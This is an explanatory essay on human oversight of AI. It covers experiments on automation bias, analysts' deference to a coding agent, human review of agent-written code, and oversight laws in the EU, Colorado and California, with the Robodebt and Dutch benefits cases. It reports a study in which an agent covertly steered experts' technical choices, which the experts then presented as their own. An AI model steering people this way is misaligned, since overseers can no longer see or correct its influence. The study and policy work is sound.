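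People seem to have had trouble using the alternatives. In a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's method often left people little to do; in a dataset about cultural knowledge, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they don't establish that the help caused the drop. Each kind of help came from a different model, and neither assistant could search the web, although the comparison models could on two datasets. Still, accuracy on the AI's errors fell by a similar amount with both kinds of help, which is a pattern anchoring would produce.

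Showing people evidence without a verdict is a promising way to reduce overreliance on AI. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, people relied too much on the AI when they saw its label, explanation and confidence, but relied on it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. A reader who gets a relevant passage still has to decide whether it supports the claim.

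Reviewers can also improve a system's accuracy without being good at detecting its mistakes. In 2025 Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested simple ways of helping people check a model when those people knew it was right most of the time. The methods gave no overall advantage, and after researching a question online, people became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed some earlier, more hopeful results, and concluded that people had probably helped because they knew things the models didn't.

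Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a reviewer knows the answers to 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. If she overrules it when she knows the answer and defers when she doesn't, they score 90 together. But she can't catch mistakes on questions she doesn't know the answer to, so once a newer model also gets those 10 right, her review no longer improves the score.

### Analysts and the agent's coin flips

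Checking an agent involves more than judging its final answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a user who has to pursue their own goal while following a fast stream of plans and actions and repeatedly approving requests to continue. They warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and of a gradual loss of the skills that checking requires. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of it on older kinds of automation. But two recent experiments have tested people who supervised agents.

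People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professionals trained in working out cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, estimating how much an advice service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and then recommending whether to expand or end it.

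In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysis required four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted its position.

On the four technical choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

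The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation largely through earlier technical choices, where a manager reading the report would be unlikely to look for its influence.

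Neither option was wrong, so none of this counts as a failure to catch errors. An analyst with no strong view may as well go along with the agent. The harm would come from many analysts using the same agent. If half of them would normally measure yield per hectare and half yield per dollar, their disagreement would show that the conclusion depends on the measure. An agent that steered nearly all of them to one measure would replace that disagreement with a shared bias, and the conclusion would look more certain than it is.

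The 86% figure may overstate the influence of an ordinary agent, which has preferences but no instruction to argue for them. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But chance can't explain so large an effect, and random assignment makes most other explanations unlikely.

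The agent may have improved the work in other ways. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. If that comparison is fair, removing the agent to protect the analysts' independence would do more harm than good. Herdağdelen and colleagues call for ways to measure this kind of deference and help experts recognise it. An agent could also present the best case for both options, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own.

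### Code that passed its checks

Programming tasks have right and wrong answers, so researchers can count how many errors people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the check didn't detect. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

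Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the automatic check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its work. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges, and the defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 of those, and then fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more by less direct routes.

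Participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done before they started the last three. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better, but they didn't check more often. This fits the idea that reviewers need feedback, though practice alone could have produced some of the gain. One participant said the feedback made them suspect "a trap in the questions", which a reviewer at work has less reason to suspect.

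Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Employers who want good checkers should therefore probably look for people who could have written the code themselves, and such people may become scarcer if agents write all the code.

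Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people check less carefully, although the 1 in 11 figure comes from just six people. The agent failed in two-thirds of the tasks, and users of a better one would see few visible failures to warn them. However, participants knew nobody would use the code, and they might have checked more carefully at work.

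### More code than people can review

In a laboratory, people have time to look at everything the agent produces, but they didn't at the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The company came close to its target in April 2026. By then the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

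| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, human reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, even though the percentage fell. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

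The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. These results are some evidence that the company could do without part of its human review once an AI also reviewed the code. But they are weak evidence about safety, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years without anyone reversing the change that caused it.

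An approval without a comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code closely and found nothing to comment on, or may have approved it without reading it. These approvals roughly doubled for the typical reviewer, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. It seems more likely that reviewers were running out of time than that the code was getting better.

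The company had few limits on its use of AI, so it may be an extreme case, but developers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

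AI reviewers have not solved the problem of review volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers who used AI for reviewing still had difficulty with the volume, perhaps because those with the most to review are the most likely to try it. The AI's comments also create work, since 89% of developers said they check whether such comments are valid.

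Reading the code an agent writes may not be enough, because the agent can also delete files or send data somewhere while it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers kept or examined records of what their agents did. Its recommendations include letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones and making mistakes easy to undo. Missed errors do much less harm when a team can quickly restore an earlier version than when its agent makes payments.

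## Laws that require human oversight

A software company can usually decide how much of an agent's work people review. But for decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, the law increasingly requires a human reviewer or gives people the right to ask for one. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that the reviewer will catch the machine's errors, though some rules also serve other purposes, such as letting people appeal.

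### What the rules ask of the reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, is the oldest of the main rules. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

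A company could try to get around the word "solely" by paying a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made evasion harder still by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

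Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

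Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, lets someone who loses out on a job, loan or similar opportunity ask for a human review. The company has to provide one only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

It is hard to check whether a reviewer accepts a tool's output by default. If a hiring tool is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 99 cases out of 100, and so will a careless one who changes one answer in every 100 at random.

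The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules under this law on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains what they mean for recruiters. If an AI tool ranks or scores an applicant and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently analysed substantial other information. Evidence that the employer has decided against the tool's output also helps.

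This starting point is more realistic than assuming that people ignore a score they have seen. But the permitted rebuttal is weaker than it looks. Claude Code steered most of the analysts' technical choices even though they had expertise and access to the data. Decisions that go against the tool are also poor evidence of good review, since most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse choices than it did. A mistaken rebuttal can seriously harm the applicant, because the law's duties to explain and reconsider a decision apply only if the tool materially influenced it.

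Businesses object for other reasons. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado to narrow the presumption and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The second complaint is fair, since reviewers' time costs money. The rules may have little force for now. Staney reports that they aren't yet final and that a court order has suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

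California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business can stay outside them by using a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, by contrast, the company may have to prove that the reviewer made the tool's influence negligible.

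### Ben Green's objection

In 2022 the scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and others required officials to be meaningfully involved. Green argued that all of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, and that research suggests people can't do this reliably.

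He thinks such policies can be worse than useless. An agency that might otherwise struggle to defend a flawed algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. For example, in 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about their limits. The ruling relies on judges to give the scores the right weight, though it is doubtful whether they can.

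Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, which would need democratic approval. A benefits agency could test its oversight by giving caseworkers several hundred old files, some with known errors in the algorithm's advice, and measuring how often they catch the errors and how often they override correct advice.

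The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists rejected most of the software's strongest warnings with no sign that this did harm, and the Wisconsin bail judge required much less unnecessary bail than following the score alone would have. But Green's proposal depends only on the weaker claim that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it, and the evidence supports that well.

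Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives. In 2023, he proposed designing institutions around distrust of them, for instance by having more than one person decide and by limiting how long overseers serve. This is compatible with Green's proposal, though an agency would still have to test whether overseers catch more errors under these arrangements.

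A more serious problem is that Green's test applies to new algorithms but not to the officials who already make the decisions. If a court needs years of evidence before it can use a risk score, its judges will keep deciding cases in the meantime without having passed any such test. An agency could avoid this double standard by testing its current staff on the same files as the algorithm and the proposed reviewers.

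### Mistaken assumptions and divided duties

The EU's own data protection watchdog shares some of Green's doubts. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, rejects several assumptions that people make about oversight:

- The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected.
- It will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Its output won't influence the person's judgement.
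- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
- The person has the authority to overrule the system.
- A person and a machine together do better than either alone.

Most experiments let participants overrule the machine at no risk to themselves, so the point about authority is easy to overlook. An official, however, may fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that the regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

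Some of the other evidence is weaker. Police officers in Durham frequently followed a tool that predicted reoffending, which EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias, but they could also have done so because the tool was usually right. Even so, EDPS sensibly concludes that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. Colorado's presumption applies a similar idea to individual decisions.

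Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They find no explanation in the article's history for why it mentions only automation bias, though algorithm aversion can also make oversight fail.

They also think the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace. Suppose a vendor puts a clear warning in its benefits software, and an agency gives each caseworker three minutes per file. The vendor may have met its duty even though the agency's time limit will lead caseworkers to accept bad advice.

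Awareness also has limited value, since teaching the students in Skitka's flight simulator about automation bias reduced only one of the two kinds of error it causes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a breach would be hard to prove, because in many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for example, require deployers to test their staff with planted errors, so that regulators could inspect test results as well as training certificates.

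### Overseeing a discriminatory AI

Lawmakers also expect human overseers to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI programmed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated.

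The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair AI, but their own preferences still influenced those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

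An invented example shows how both kinds of bias can reach the final decision. An employer has 100 vacancies, each with one male and one female finalist. Reviewers who slightly prefer men overturn 10% of the recommendations to hire a man and 20% of those to hire a woman.

| | Men recommended | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Fair AI | 50 | 55 |
| Discriminatory AI | 70 | 69 |

The reviewers introduce bias when the AI is fair, and when it discriminates, their corrections almost cancel out, leaving its bias nearly intact. The employer would gain far more from fixing the AI than from adding these reviewers, but it would also need to deal with the reviewers' preferences.

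The decisions were hypothetical, and professionals might be more careful with real applicants. But even careful and fair reviewers would probably struggle to detect discrimination, because a recommendation to hire one man over one woman may be reasonable on its own. The discrimination becomes visible only across many decisions, so a reviewer who judges one pair at a time can't see it. An analyst could find it quickly from a table of all the recommendations.

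*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained. The experiment is evidence against relying on real-time oversight to prevent discrimination, but it didn't test systemic oversight.

### Hearing an appeal

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In 2023 the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed several others, such as making a decision seem legitimate, protecting the dignity of the person affected and giving someone responsibility for the outcome. They argued that lawmakers should specify which of these roles they want the human to play, because each requires different skills and powers.

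Hearing appeals is a more promising use of a reviewer's time than routine checking, because the cases come from people who think a decision is wrong. Suppose a machine is right in 99% of all decisions but only 80% of those that people appeal, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors. Reviewing appeals then lowers accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly changes more than 7.5% of the machine's correct decisions. If the reviewer checked every decision, that limit would be 0.3%. The person appealing may also provide evidence that the machine didn't have. But appeals miss mistakes in people's favour, and those who are harmed most may be the least able to appeal.

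Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what an appeal can add. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the earnings people had reported with their annual tax records. If someone didn't supply other evidence, the system divided their annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed unemployment benefit while out of work, the system could calculate that they owed money.

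Before Robodebt, staff would often have asked the employer for payslips. The scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with records from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A person who asked when each recipient had worked would have found the problem. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt.

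A right to human review does little good if the reviewer can only confirm that officials followed the rules. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay childcare benefits, often in full because of small mistakes or missing documents. Parents could go to court, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the law that required full repayment. The judges were human and independent of the software, but they applied the same bad rule.

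### Giving reasons

The Dutch affair also shows why someone affected by a decision needs to know the reasons for it. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which benefit claims to check, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 Amnesty International investigation, an official reviewed the claims with high scores but wasn't told why a score was high. The official therefore couldn't explain the suspicion to a parent, or notice that nationality had contributed to it.

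Giving reasons doesn't always require a human reviewer, since software can report that an applicant's income was above a limit. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make the company, rather than a human reviewer, responsible for explaining decisions. A company would break the law if it couldn't explain how a tool had influenced a decision, and telling a rejected applicant that the decision followed internal standards wouldn't be enough.

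A person is more useful when someone disputes whether a reason is good. If a landlord's software sets a higher deposit because a tenant has no recent rental history, an employee can learn that the tenant spent three years caring for a parent and decide that the gap doesn't matter. But a reviewer's explanation may not give the real reason for the decision, as with the analysts who repeated Claude Code's arguments, mostly without mentioning the agent.

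### Bearing responsibility

Requiring a person to approve a decision makes it easy to hold someone responsible when the decision goes wrong, but that person may have had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

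*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the problem of having responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The Uber operator in Tempe was partly in this position. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber despite the company's own failings, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she could have watched the road, so a clerk who has thirty seconds per file and no access to the evidence is a clearer example.

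After the benefits scandals, by contrast, the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and an Australian royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name in 2023. Neither country needed a reviewer to have signed off each case to hold leaders responsible, though it took years and, in Australia, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents. A law meant to make someone responsible could name a senior official who must approve the system, publish its error rates and answer for them. That official would have more power to prevent harm than any caseworker, and it would be harder to make a junior employee take the blame.

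### Stopping a system

A reviewer who corrects one case helps the next person only if someone acts on the pattern of errors. The Australian government didn't appeal against Carney's ruling, which was unpublished and set no precedent. It kept using averaging to raise debts until November 2019. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, warned in a memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the advice.

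Both had seen the problem clearly but lacked the power to stop the scheme, so better training or more time would have made little difference. An agency could give reviewers some of that power by agreeing in advance to pause the system if they overturn too many decisions. Suppose it expects them to overturn 5% of appealed decisions. If they overturn 15 of the first 100, a result that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and the agency would have to pause the system until it knew why. This would work only if people can appeal easily and the reviewers aren't bound by the same mistake, as the Dutch judges were.

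Under the AI Act, deployers who have reason to think that a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. But the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic. The Act therefore probably wouldn't cover a European government's copy of the scheme, though the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could still apply.
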